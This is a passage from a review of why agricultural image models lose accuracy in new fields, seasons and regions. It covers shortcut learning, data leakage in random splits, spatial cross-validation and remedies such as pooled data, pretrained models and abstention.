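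| *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* | other rice datasets | macro-F1 | 71.9% → 43.6% |

An average of these drops would mean little because the methods differ and the choice of measure can change the result considerably. The network in the second row has an accuracy of 28.57% but a macro-F1 of 20.73%. *GreenAid* (Talaat, Tawfik and Shaban, 2026) lists later PlantDoc accuracies of 60%, 68% and 75.7%, and one of 83% on another field collection, FieldPlant.

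Distribution shift explains only part of the drop. When Nalwanga and colleagues trained the same classifier on PlantDoc's own training images, it scored 57.37% on the PlantDoc test. So about 46 of the 87 points lost by the PlantVillage model come from training on a different dataset. The other 41 or so remain even after training on PlantDoc, either because its images are harder to classify or because it has only about 2,000 training images.

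Ho-Lam and Nguyen attribute the drop in their test to shortcuts. They made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the network's diagnoses. In the examples they show, over 80% of the influence came from outside the leaf, even for some correct diagnoses. This fits their explanation, but they show only a few examples. The maps also come from PlantDoc images, so they don't show which areas the network used on PlantVillage.

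### Light, cameras and distance

A model can also fail without any shortcut, because the same leaf produces different pixels under different light or through a different camera. In each color channel, a camera records roughly the product of the light falling on the leaf, the share that the leaf reflects and the sensitivity of the sensor, and the model receives only that product. Suppose a healthy leaf reflects half as much red as green, and a yellowing leaf three-quarters as much. If evening light has 1.5 times as much red relative to green as noon light, the healthy leaf's red-to-green ratio becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the same as the yellowing leaf's at noon. A model that learned to recognize yellowing from photographs taken at noon could report disease in a healthy plant. A camera with a different sensor or automatic color correction can cause the same mistake.

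*From laboratory to field* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) mentions uneven light, shadows, bright spots and varied leaf angles in field images. A bright spot can resemble a lesion, and a shadow can hide one. A photo taken from the wrong angle may not show the symptom at all. As Wang notes, the yellow blotches of downy mildew appear mainly on the upper side of grape leaves, and a person standing under a trellis sees the underside.

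A symptom can disappear from an image when the camera is too far away. The width of ground that one pixel covers is the camera's height times the pixel's width on the sensor, divided by the focal length. For a drone at 20 metres with pixels of 0.0024 mm and a focal length of 8.8 mm, that is about 5.5 mm. A lesion 2 mm across would fill about an eighth of one pixel's area, so it would only slightly change the pixel's colour. Wang calculates that a drone could not detect lesions of around a millimetre at any practical flying height.

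Shrinking a good photograph in software can do the same damage. Zhang and Feng (2026), in *A Dual-Side Synergistic LoRA Framework*, warn that it can remove small early lesions. Mohanty and colleagues shrank their images to 256 by 256 pixels, which does little harm when one leaf fills the frame. In a photograph of a plant 40 cm across, each pixel would cover 1.6 mm, so the 2 mm lesion would be little more than one pixel wide.

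### Plants, soil and management

The plants themselves also change. Yang and colleagues note that one disease can look different depending on the climate and how farmers manage the crop. In the Molhi and colleagues experiment, the remaining errors involved tomato diseases with similar symptoms, early and late stages of disease, and healthy leaves with slight mechanical damage. A hailstorm would produce many more of these damaged leaves. New varieties can also have differently shaped leaves, although this reduced accuracy only slightly among the related cowpea lines.

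A weed detector trained on bare, dark soil may find plants partly by their contrast with it. Straw left from the previous crop makes the background pale and streaky, and covers parts of small weeds. Where crop rows are regular, the model can also learn to tell crops from weeds by their position, in which case it would tend to miss weeds within the row and flag crop plants outside it.

Weeds that were absent from training cause a different error. A standard classifier assigns probabilities that add up to 100% across the classes it was trained on, so an unfamiliar weed always receives a familiar label. If that label is "crop", the sprayer doesn't spray the weed. A detector can leave an unfamiliar object unboxed, but it may draw a box anyway, as Wang's grape detector did.

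### Early and late seasons in satellite images

From space, many green crops look alike on a single day. Crop-mapping models therefore rely on how each field changes over the season. A common measure is the normalized difference vegetation index, or NDVI:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Green leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb red light, so NDVI rises as a crop covers the soil, levels off, and falls as the crop ripens. A model that receives images by calendar date learns the NDVI values each crop usually has on each date.

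A warm spring moves the whole curve earlier. The value on a given date changes by roughly the slope of the curve times the number of days it moves. If the NDVI of wheat normally rises by 0.02 a day in April, a season that runs ten days early raises the NDVI in an April image by about 0.2. In early June, when the curve is nearly flat, the same ten-day shift has almost no effect.

Whether this causes an error depends on the other crops. Winter barley usually ripens before winter wheat, so in an early year a field of ripening wheat can have the values that barley normally has on that date. The model then labels it barley, although only the wheat's timing is unusual. The warm Swiss winter of 2024 shifted wheat development earlier, and a cold spring or late planting shifts crop development later. Kolluru and colleagues' out-of-season images, which lowered Prithvi's accuracy by 27 points, were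 a much more extreme version of this shift in timing.

Moving every date by the same number of days would not fully correct the problem, because neighboring farmers plant at different times, and a hot, dry summer can shorten ripening without changing when spring growth occurs. Clouds can also change the apparent timing, even in a normal year. If they hide the field in April, the model may receive an image taken weeks later.

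### When disease becomes rarer

As with the blight detector in a quiet year, alarms become less reliable when a disease is rare. Consider a detector with 90% sensitivity (another word for recall) and 90% specificity, the share of healthy plants that it correctly leaves unflagged. In two fields of 1,000 plants each, it gives these results:

| | Half the plants sick | 5% of plants sick |
|---|---|---|
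| Sick plants | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 90% | 32% |

The detector classifies about 90% of plants correctly in both fields, so its accuracy doesn't show that a larger share of its alarms are false in the second. That share is larger because the second field has many more healthy plants to flag by mistake. For 90% of its alarms there to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

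Confidence scores also need to be corrected for how common the disease is in the new field. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy plants gives one plant a 90% chance of disease, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a field where 5% of plants are sick, or odds of 1 to 19, the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a 32% chance. A developer can make this correction without retraining the model, but needs a rough estimate of how common the disease is there. The correction also assumes that symptoms look the same in both settings. In a year with little disease, many infections may be mild, which would lower the model's sensitivity too.

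### What more images can and cannot cure

Mohanty and colleagues expected that more images, and more varied ones, would be enough to raise accuracy outside PlantVillage substantially. Noyan disputes this, and the evidence mostly supports Noyan on adding more images of the same kind. One of Mohanty and colleagues' networks reached 98.21% on PlantVillage after training on only a fifth of the images, and training on four times as many added about one point. The extra images could not have weakened the shortcut either, because each new image from the same photography sessions repeats it.

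Images from new sources can help, but they can also introduce new shortcuts. In an extended version of PlantVillage that Noyan describes, 18 of the 58 classes contain only field photographs and 28 contain only laboratory photographs. A model can rule out many wrong classes just by recognizing whether a photograph was taken in a field or a laboratory. To prevent this, a developer needs images of every class from every setting.

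The share of training images from each source also matters. Nalwanga and colleagues pooled six collections from Africa, Asia and the United States, including PlantDoc's own training images. The standard classifier then scored 37.93% on PlantDoc, compared with 11.46% after training on PlantVillage alone and 57.37% after training on PlantDoc alone. PlantDoc makes up only about 1.5% of the pool, so the other images probably dominated training. The pooled model also had to distinguish more classes.

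Zhang and Feng report a more encouraging result from training on field photographs and testing on PlantVillage. They adapted Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, using between 1,200 and 50,841 training images from one collection. As the training set grew, accuracy on other images from that collection rose from 82.5% to 98.8%, and accuracy on PlantVillage also rose, to 96.0%. More images from one collection can therefore improve accuracy on another if they are varied enough, though PlantVillage's single leaves on plain backgrounds are an easier test than a field. Qwen2.5-VL's original training data may also have included PlantVillage, which has been public since 2015.

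A developer can prepare a model for changes in light, soil or growth stage by adding photographs from other days and fields, but another thousand from the same afternoon add almost no new conditions. Preparing it for changes in seasonal timing requires photographs from more years, because those from a single year cover only one spring, however many fields they include. More images don't help if the lesions are too small for the camera to capture. More training images may reduce false alarms somewhat, but they can't show how common a disease is this year, so someone has to inspect a sample of plants in the new field.

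## Why do published test scores miss these failures?

A test on images from the same field and afternoon as the training images can't show whether a model relies on that field's soil or light. Developers who photographed only one field have no other images to test on, but those with images from many fields often create the same problem when they split the data.

### How a random split leaks information

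If a collection has 30 photographs of one plant and the developer sets aside a random third of the images for testing, about 20 photographs of that plant go into training and 10 into the test. The model can label those 10 correctly by recognizing the plant or the bench behind it. Researchers call this data leakage because information about the test answers reaches the model during training.

In *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, Wang and Choi (2026) describe how they found leakage in their own work. They had extended a standard network to detect faint disease symptoms on strawberry plants, and the first version of their paper reported an average improvement of 11% over it. Then they read the image file names, which recorded the greenhouse, plant and date. For each of three disorders, the 1,000 diseased images came from only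 33 to 73 plants, photographed repeatedly over several months. Under their random split, 92% to 99.8% of those plants appeared in both the training and test sets.

They retrained both networks with three splits. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for diseased and healthy images, in percent.

| Disorder | Network | Random images | New plants | New greenhouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
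| Tipburn | extended | 95.9 | 90.0 | 81.5 |
| Tipburn | standard | 94.7 | 90.8 | 87.8 |
| Phytophthora blight | extended | 99.5 | 98.9 | 82.1 |
| Phytophthora blight | standard | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Fusarium wilt | extended | 99.1 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Fusarium wilt | standard | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The extended network scores higher than the other network for all three disorders on the random split, but lower for all three in new greenhouses. Leakage can therefore make the wrong model look better, as well as inflating both models' scores. Each score comes from only three training runs, all with the same random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), so the 17-point drop for Phytophthora blight may be partly due to chance. But when Wang and Choi repeated the new-plant test with five different seeds, the two networks performed about equally, and Wang and Choi withdrew the claim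 of an improvement.

Even the new-plant scores are probably too high. No greenhouse supplied both healthy and diseased images for any disorder, so a model could distinguish healthy from diseased plants just by recognizing the greenhouse. All the images also come from 2022, so none of the three splits tests a new season.

Removing duplicate images solves only part of the problem. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* (2026) reports an experiment on pictures of cervical cells, each cut from a larger microscope image. When the training set included other cells from the same microscope images as the test cells, accuracy rose by 1.73 percentage points, although the number of training pictures stayed the same. The gain was almost as large for test cells that shared no pixels with any training picture (1.68 points) as for those that did (1.78). The model benefited from having seen the same slide under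 the same light, which a search for duplicates would not have caught.

A model may score well without using the image. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (Kang, 2026) re-examined a study that reported a macro-F1 of 90.4% from combining photographs of greenhouse crops with readings such as temperature and humidity. For 91.9% of the test images, at least one training image had exactly the same readings. Kang trained a simple classifier on only the date and time of each photograph, and it matched the published score. This can only work if photographs from the same session mostly share a label. A classifier that used only the sensor readings scored 88.5% on a random split, but 65.3% when Kang kept all images with the same readings together in either the training set or the test set.

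For rice leaves, *Knowledge-guided multi-task learning with cascade out-of-distribution rejection for rice leaf disease diagnosis* reports 96.3% accuracy when clusters of near-duplicates stay together. This is about 3.5 points lower than with a random split, and the error rate rises from well under 1% to almost 4%. *CropCop* (2026) describes a collection with 120 plant-health classes in which 3,233 duplicate pairs crossed the boundaries of the original split. After its developers rebuilt the split without these pairs, a classifier given only the image borders still reached 23.7% accuracy, far above chance. The developers therefore avoid calling their main score a measure of field performance.

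Many researchers say they have to split images at random because the public collections don't record which images show the same plant. Talaat and colleagues give this reason for their random split of PlantVillage and acknowledge that their score may be an upper bound. *Attention-enhanced YOLOv8n-CLS for lightweight and efficient tomato leaf disease classification* contains a similar warning. But Talaat and colleagues used a version of about 87,000 images, which someone had enlarged with altered copies of the originals, and they split it after the copies were added. The training set could therefore contain altered copies of test images, and preventing this doesn't require knowing which images show the same plant. The leaf classifier in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) made no errors on 800 near-duplicates of its training images, which shows how little such a test can reveal.

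### How many independent images a test set contains

Suppose a developer avoids leakage by testing only on fields that are absent from training. Images from the same field still tend to succeed or fail together, because they share the same light and soil. A thousand of them therefore say less about the model's accuracy in other fields than a thousand images from a thousand fields would. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

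effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of test images, m is the number per field, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results for two images from the same field. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each result has variance σ², the average of m results from one field has variance (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), because each result is correlated with the m − 1 others. Averaging over n/m independent fields gives (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The average over k independent images would have variance σ²/k, and the effective sample size is the value of k that makes the two variances equal.

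With 1,000 images from five fields, m is 200. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, and the effective sample size is 1,000/60.7, or about 16.5 independent images. For a model that scores 80%, the usual calculation for 1,000 images gives a margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points, but the correct margin is roughly ±19.

| Test images | Fields | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
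| 1,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.3 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 91 |

Taking ten times as many photographs in the same five fields barely increases the effective sample size, which can't exceed the number of fields divided by ρ, here 5 / 0.3 ≈ 16.7. The value of 0.3 is only an example, and a developer can estimate the real ρ from how much the model's accuracy varies between fields.

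The formula doesn't correct for leakage. It assumes that the test fields are a random sample of the fields where farmers will use the model, and that none of them is in the training set. With a random split, the 1,000 images measure accuracy quite precisely, but only in the five fields the model was trained on.

### How few weed studies test a new place

*Mitigating Domain Drift in Multi Species Segmentation with DINOv2* (Picon, Eguskiza et al., 2025) lists 15 earlier weed-recognition studies and how each tested its model. Two tested on images from locations absent from training, one on images from a later date, and one on images from a sensor not used in training. None combined a new location with a later date.

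Seven of the studies used images from only one field, farm or location, so they couldn't test their models on a new one. Eight had images from more than one, but six of those didn't test on a new one either, including two by Picon and colleagues themselves, who had images from several fields in two countries.

The list summarizes related work and is not a systematic review, so the true share across all weed studies could be higher or lower. It also partly conflicts with the accompanying text, which includes the two studies listed as using new locations among those that tested under familiar conditions. If the text is right, the count may be lower than two.

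### What the Global Wheat Challenge changed

Wheat-head researchers recognized the problem early. *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset* says that training on one part of a trial field and testing on the rest is a common strategy, and calls it "a fundamental flaw". The dataset's creators had cut up to six square images from each photograph, so a random split could have put pieces of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. For their 2020 competition, they instead used images from Europe and North America for training and images from Australia, Japan and China for testing.

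But the competition had a second split, between the validation images, on which entrants could check their scores up to 50 times during the contest, and the hidden test images that decided the final ranking. *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers drew both at random from the same collections. A change that happened to suit one Japanese field would therefore raise both the validation score and the final score, even if it made the detector worse everywhere else.

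In 2021 the organizers used different sessions for validation and test, but not always different places. *Global Wheat Head Detection 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) lists images from Gatton, Australia, in both sets, taken in 2015 for validation and in 2020 for the test.

The organizers also changed how they averaged the scores. In 2020 every image counted equally, and 994 of the 1,276 validation and test images came from one site in Japan on one day. A detector that improved by one point at that site gained about 0.78 points overall, while the same improvement on the 20 Chinese images added less than 0.02 points. In 2021 the organizers averaged accuracy within each session and then across sessions, so each session counted equally.

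*Global Wheat Challenge 2020* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2021) rescored a sample of the 2020 entries with equal weight for each collection of images, to see how much the weighting mattered.

| Official rank in 2020 | Rank after rescoring |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | below 100 |
| 9 | 2 |

The new weights probably don't explain all of this. The rescoring also used corrected labels and a new implementation of the accuracy measure, which alone would have altered the ranking. The official top three were within 0.6 percentage points of one another, so small differences could reorder them. Equal weights also have a drawback, because the tiny Chinese collection counts as much as the Japanese one even though a few unusual images can move its average a lot. Some Australian images contain no wheat heads, and a single false box in one of them lowers its accuracy from 100% to zero.

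The 2021 ranking is also less certain than it looks. The winner scored 70.0% and the next two entries 69.5%, averaged over 18 test sessions whose accuracies ranged from about 20% to 80%. Because all the detectors struggled in the same sessions, comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual scores. But a half-point lead is still very small, and the organizers say luck may have played a role.

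### The dispute over held-out regions

Researchers who make environmental maps usually test by cross-validation, in which they divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. They disagree about whether to hold out whole regions for testing. Their debate is mostly about forests, but the same question applies to any crop map.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted the mass of living trees in central African forests from satellite, climate and terrain data. Their reference data covered about 60,000 squares of one kilometre. With random cross-validation, the model had an R² of 0.53, so it seemed to explain about half the variation. When they held out whole clusters of squares, R² fell to 0.14. When they instead removed all the training data within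 about 50 km of each test square, R² was 0.15, and when they extended that distance beyond 100 km, it was practically zero.

A second model, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well as the first at every distance. Ploton and colleagues could also use the satellite, climate and terrain data to predict a square's location to within about 25 km. They conclude that the first model mostly identified each square's location and predicted a biomass similar to that of nearby training squares, which is the same shortcut as recognizing a greenhouse.

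In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 training points, estimated the error with several methods, and repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points.

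Random cross-validation was nearly correct when the training points were spread over the whole area, but too optimistic when they were clustered. Both methods that held out regions were too pessimistic, especially the one that removed all training data within 350 km of each test point. A circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the study area, so the model often had to predict for conditions it had never seen, even though the real map had training points nearby.

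Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. A mapmaker chooses new test locations at random, with every location in the area having a known, nonzero probability of selection, and measures the true value at each one. The average error on this sample is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, even if some test points are close to training points, because some locations on the map are also close to them.

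The two sides estimate different quantities. Wadoux and colleagues want the average error over a particular map, including the parts near training data. Holding out regions estimates the error in places far from any training data. Ploton and colleagues found a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare with random cross-validation and 77.5 with held-out clusters. If these were the true errors near and far from the training data, a map with 90% of its area near the data would have an overall error of √(0.9 × 56.5² + 0.1 × 77.5²), or about 59. With only 10% near, the error would be about 76. The same model can therefore map one area fairly well and another poorly.

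The criticism of random cross-validation holds for central Africa on either view. The forest data form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found in a simulation that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered data. But they dispute that holding out regions gives the right figure.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) replied to both sides in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. They repeated the Amazon simulation and added two cases, including one in which the model had to map an entirely new region. They propose measuring how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point, then dividing the data so that the distances between test and training points follow a similar distribution. If the training points cover the area evenly, the result is close to a random split, and if the map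 extends far beyond them, it is close to holding out regions.

This method gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region. Even holding out regions overestimated accuracy there, because the new region had conditions absent from the training data. So a model that scores well in one held-out region can still do poorly in the next. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy only for places whose conditions resemble the training data. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

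Some agricultural researchers now state what their tests measure. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) studies cameras that help farm machines judge where they can drive, and it specifies that its tests measure "transfer to an unseen site, not map accuracy".

An agency mapping this year's crops can follow the advice of Wadoux and colleagues and visit a random sample of fields, but the developer of a weed detector for next spring can't yet sample next spring's fields. The closest substitute is to test on whole past years held out of training. Each year then takes the place of a field in the effective sample size formula, so a test on two held-out years contains only two examples of how seasons can differ, even if it includes thousands of images from many farms.

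## What reduces the loss, and by how much?

A remedy can raise a model's score in a new field without reducing the loss from distribution shift, as the newer wheat-head detectors may have done. To tell whether the loss has shrunk, a developer needs scores on both new and familiar data, with and without the remedy, but few studies report all four.

### Images from more sources

The most obvious remedy is to train on images taken under more conditions. *AgrI Challenge* (Brahimi, Laabassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in Algiers in which eleven student teams and the organizers photographed six tree species with more than 40 models of phone and camera. Each group decided what to photograph and how. Brahimi and colleagues then trained two standard networks, either on one group's images or on the pooled images of eleven groups, and tested them on images from the groups left out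 of training. The table gives average accuracy over twelve runs.

| Network | Trained on | Other images from the same groups | Images from new groups | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | one group | 97.4% | 81.2% | 16.2 |
| DenseNet121 | eleven groups | 98.1% | 95.3% | 2.8 |
| Swin Transformer | one group | 98.6% | 87.2% | 11.4 |
| Swin Transformer | eleven groups | 98.8% | 97.0% | 1.8 |

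Single runs could be much worse. DenseNet121 had a gap of 30.3 points when trained only on the organizers' pictures, while its largest gap with pooled training was 10.8 points.

Pooling also gave the networks about eleven times as many images, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. The single-group runs suggest that it explains much of it. DenseNet121 reached only 75.5% accuracy on other groups' images when trained on one group's 6,556 images, but 81.6% when trained on another group's 2,540. Across all twelve groups, the rank correlation between the number of images and accuracy on other groups' images is about 0.5. Training on a pool cut down to the size of one group's collection would separate the effect of variety from that of image count.

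A bigger problem is that all the teams worked at one agronomy school on the same two days, so neither season nor region varied. Several teams probably photographed the same trees, so a network trained on the pooled images may have been tested on trees that were also in its training set. Duplicate images may also remain in the data. Brahimi and colleagues report removing 7,209 surplus copies, many of them pictures that teams had shared. Yet their final count for the student teams, 47,367 images, is exactly the sum of the totals they list for the teams' original collections. Either those totals already excluded the copies, or the copies stayed in and the pooled scores are too high.

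The competition is therefore good evidence that pooling helps with new photographers and phones, but it can't show how much pooling helps in a new country.

### Larger pretrained models

Few developers can photograph every region, but they can start from a model already trained on a huge number of other images. DINOv2, the general-purpose vision model used to measure distribution shift in the cowpea study, was trained without labels. It learned to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same image and to predict what hidden patches contained.

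Picon and colleagues used DINOv2 to label every pixel in photographs of herbicide trials by plant species. They trained on images taken in Germany and Spain between 2018 and 2020, and compared the new model with their earlier, smaller network. They scored both by F1, averaged over classes.

| Test images | Earlier network | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Phones and cameras, 2023, three countries | 0.24 | 0.77 |
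| The US images among these | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Drones at 6 metres, 2024 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On the 2023 images, DINOv2 lost 0.10 and the earlier network lost 0.29, so the larger model really did resist that change better. It had far more trouble in the United States, which supplied no training images, although that score rests on 37 photographs and has a margin of error of 0.14. On drone images DINOv2 lost 0.43, slightly more than the earlier network's 0.40. It was still three times as accurate there, but only because it started from a much higher score. (Picon and colleagues also replaced the decoder, the part of the network that turns image features into a map of species, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement.)

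Even 0.44 overstates how well the model finds weeds, because the average includes soil, which is easy, and three crops that scored between 0.84 and 0.93. For the eleven weed species in the training data, the average F1 was 0.83 under familiar conditions and only 0.31 on drone images. Much of the error came from false alarms. The model found 75% of the redroot pigweed pixels in the drone images, but only about 10% of the pixels it labelled pigweed were correct.

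When the species is uncertain, a model can still identify the broader plant group. Suppose it assigns a pixel these probabilities: pigweed 32%, barnyard grass 28%, green foxtail 22% and crabgrass 18%. Pigweed is the most likely species, but the other three are all grasses and total 68%. Picon and colleagues' method adds up the probabilities within each group, then selects the most likely option at each level, starting with the broadest. Here it would select the grass family and then barnyard grass. The model could also stop at "grass", which may be enough for a farmer choosing a herbicide that kills grasses.

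On the drone images, F1 was 0.44 for species, 0.68 for families and 0.88 for botanical classes, which separate grasses from broadleaf plants. Broad categories are easier for any model, and the earlier network also reached 0.75 for classes. Picon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the model confusing plants with the background of soil and dead vegetation. Excluding background pixels raises the family score to 0.83, which fits their explanation. But it raises the species score only to 0.53, so the model must also be confusing many species with one another.

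To test whether a model pretrained on crops does better than a general one, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FoMo4Wheat*, continued DINOv2's training on 2.5 million wheat images from 30 sites in 10 countries. They then froze both the wheat-trained model and the original DINOv2, and trained the same kind of small add-on to each model for each task. The figures are for the largest version of each model.

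| Task | Measure | DINOv2 | FoMo4Wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat disease, 80 labelled images | mean average precision | 78.8% | 88.9% |
| Wheat disease, 320 labelled images | mean average precision | 92.9% | 96.5% |
| Outlining heads, stems and leaves | mIoU | 70.6% | 76.5% |
| Wheat heads from the ground | mAP@50 | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| Wheat heads from a drone at 6 metres | mAP@50 | 78.2% | 80.2% |
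| Wheat heads from a drone at 10 metres | mAP@50 | 55.4% | 56.0% |

Wheat pretraining helped most when labels were scarce, which is useful to a breeder who can label only a few dozen pictures. It is much less clear whether it reduces the loss from distribution shift. FoMo4Wheat was slightly more accurate than the other model on both ground and drone images, but both models scored 18 points lower on the 10-metre drone images than on the ground images. The two sets also come from different places, so height isn't the only difference between them. The 10-metre images come from Yangling in China, which also supplied about a third of the pretraining images. For most of the other tasks, Han and colleagues do not say that they held out whole sites or years, so the gains on those tasks may not carry over to a new site or year.

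### General models that answer in words

Vision-language models such as Google's Gemini can answer questions about a photograph without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot use. If they worked well on crops, a farmer might not need a specialized model. *BananaVLM* (2026) compares five Gemini versions with a smaller model adapted using about 800 labelled banana images.

The best Gemini score for naming the disease was 42.4% on images from the collection that supplied those 800, and 23.9% on images from outside it. The adapted model scored 92.2% and 83.3%. Distribution shift may not explain all of its nine-point loss. The Gemini models, which were not adapted to either collection, also all scored much lower on the outside images, which suggests that those images are harder. The only Pro model tested was Gemini 2.5, and the newer versions were all from the lighter Flash series,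 so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that anyone can download. The cause may be a lack of knowledge about crops more than a failure to pick up visual detail. For *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of the models' image-processing parts. The classifiers could separate the agricultural categories, so this output contained the visual information even when the full model gave the wrong answer. Having the model reason for longer brought limited gains, because reasoning can't supply facts about a disease that the model never learned. This helps explain why a few hundred labelled images helped so much with bananas.

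### Training a model to ignore the field

A developer with images from several fields can also change the training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all the images, and a model can reduce that error by learning any shortcut that works in most of the training fields. Two well-known alternatives take into account which field each image came from.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, discourages the model from representing different fields differently. It compares the features (the numbers in each image's embedding) between fields, both their averages and how they vary together, and adds a penalty for any difference:

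training loss = average error + λ × (difference in feature statistics between fields)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. If one field has red soil and another has black soil, a feature that tracks soil color will differ between them, and the penalty pushes the network to drop it. But if one wheat field is ripe and the other is still green, or one has twice as many heads, the features should differ, and the penalty can remove information the model needs.

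Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains a model to minimize the average error in its worst training field. That error is an upper limit for any mixture of the training fields, because the mixture's expected error is a weighted average of the errors in each field. If the worst field has an error of 20%, changing the proportions of the fields cannot push the expected error above 20%. The guarantee covers only fields like those in training, so it doesn't extend to a new field with unfamiliar soil. Group DRO can also focus training on a field that is hard only because it was labelled badly.

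In the *WILDS* comparison, such methods generally failed to beat ordinary training, and the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data remained. *WILDS* also warns that success on artificial shifts, such as recolored digits, may not carry over to real ones. One method it cites improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

That comparison covers the methods available in 2020, and newer ones may do better. ExPLoRA later improved results on the benchmark's wheat test, but it did so by further training a large pretrained model on unlabeled images from the new domain, so its gain is not evidence that newer methods do better without such images. A developer can use this approach only after someone has photographed the new fields.

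### Synthetic images and a few local labels

Labelling is the most laborious step for a breeder because an expert has to draw a box around every flower. Kamangir and colleagues tried to avoid most of this work with computer graphics. They built three-dimensional cowpea plants in Helios, a program that simulates how light travels through a canopy, and rendered 1,000 images for flowers and 1,000 for pods. The position of every flower is stored in the program, so it can label the images automatically.

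Rendered images lack a real camera's noise, blur and compression, so Kamangir and colleagues added these effects and searched for the settings that brought the synthetic images statistically closest to real, unlabeled photographs. They also kept the renderer's full range of brightness, which ordinary image files lose. For flowers at Kearney, training on synthetic images alone gave an mAP@50 of 2.6% with ordinary files and no added effects. Making both changes raised it to 22.8%, which was still far too low for the detector to be usable.

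Adding real pictures from the target site helped much more. With one labelled Kearney image, the flower score was about the same with the synthetic images (29.5%) as without them (31.0%). With five it reached 51.8%, and with ten, 56.4%. The synthetic images raised the pod score most when there was only one real image, from 8.9% to 35.4%. These scores are averages over ten random choices of the real images, because one photograph can be much more useful than another.

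Kamangir and colleagues say that five images are enough to match the "real-data baseline" for flowers at Kearney. That baseline is a detector trained at Davis, which lost a third of its accuracy when used at Kearney. The table compares the ten-image results with this kind of baseline and with a detector whose real training images came from all four environments.

| Test | Synthetic plus 10 local images | Real images from the other place or year | Real images from all environments |
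|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, Kearney | 56.4 | 51.7 | 76.3 |
| Pods, Kearney | 47.9 | 51.3 | 65.1 |
| Flowers, 2022 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 76.3 |
| Pods, 2022 | 35.2 | 50.2 | 65.1 |

For flowers at Kearney, ten local images and the synthetic ones recovered 4.7 of the 24.6 points lost, or about a fifth. In the other three rows the detector did worse than one trained on real images from elsewhere. (The last column is only a rough ceiling, since its test images came from all four environments.)

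The gains look weaker across years, partly because the baseline for flowers was stronger. The flower detector for 2022 scored 60.5%, higher than the 56.4% for Kearney, but it fell short of its baseline because that baseline was trained on real 2023 images from both stations. For pods, the method itself did worse in 2022. The 2022 figures are also slightly optimistic because they come from the best of several versions of the synthetic images.

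A breeder who already has labelled images from Davis would want to know whether adding ten Kearney images helps, but Kamangir and colleagues did not test that combination. It might work better than the synthetic images, and it needs no graphics program.

Tuning synthetic images to be more like real ones did not always improve detection. With ordinary image files, tuning reduced the measured difference by 26%, but average accuracy before adding any real images stayed at about 9%. With files that kept the full range of brightness, a similar reduction raised accuracy from 12.2% to 15.3%. Developers still need some labelled real images to check whether the tuning worked.

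### Models that know when to abstain

None of these remedies eliminates the loss, so a model will still fail on some images, which could be passed to a person instead. The usual method is to withhold the model's answer when its confidence falls below a set level, or when the image's features lie more than a set distance from those of the training images.

How much this helps depends on how many errors the flag catches and how many correct answers it withholds. Suppose a hypothetical disease model gets 800 of 1,000 diagnoses right, and the flag catches 70% of the wrong ones but also stops 10% of the right ones. It withholds 220 answers, and 92% of the remaining 780 are correct. In a new region, where the model gets only 500 right, the same flag withholds 400 answers, and 75% of the remaining 600 are correct. The accuracy of the answers users see therefore falls considerably, even if the flag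 works as well as before. The rise in withheld answers from 22% to 40% would at least show users that something had changed.

The flag may become less reliable, because distribution shift can distort the confidence score too. Nearly all of Prithvi's answers on the out-of-season images of Urbana were wrong, yet a typical answer would still have passed a 50% confidence threshold. Feature distance gave a better warning in the cowpea study, but that study used it to compare whole sets of images, not individual images.

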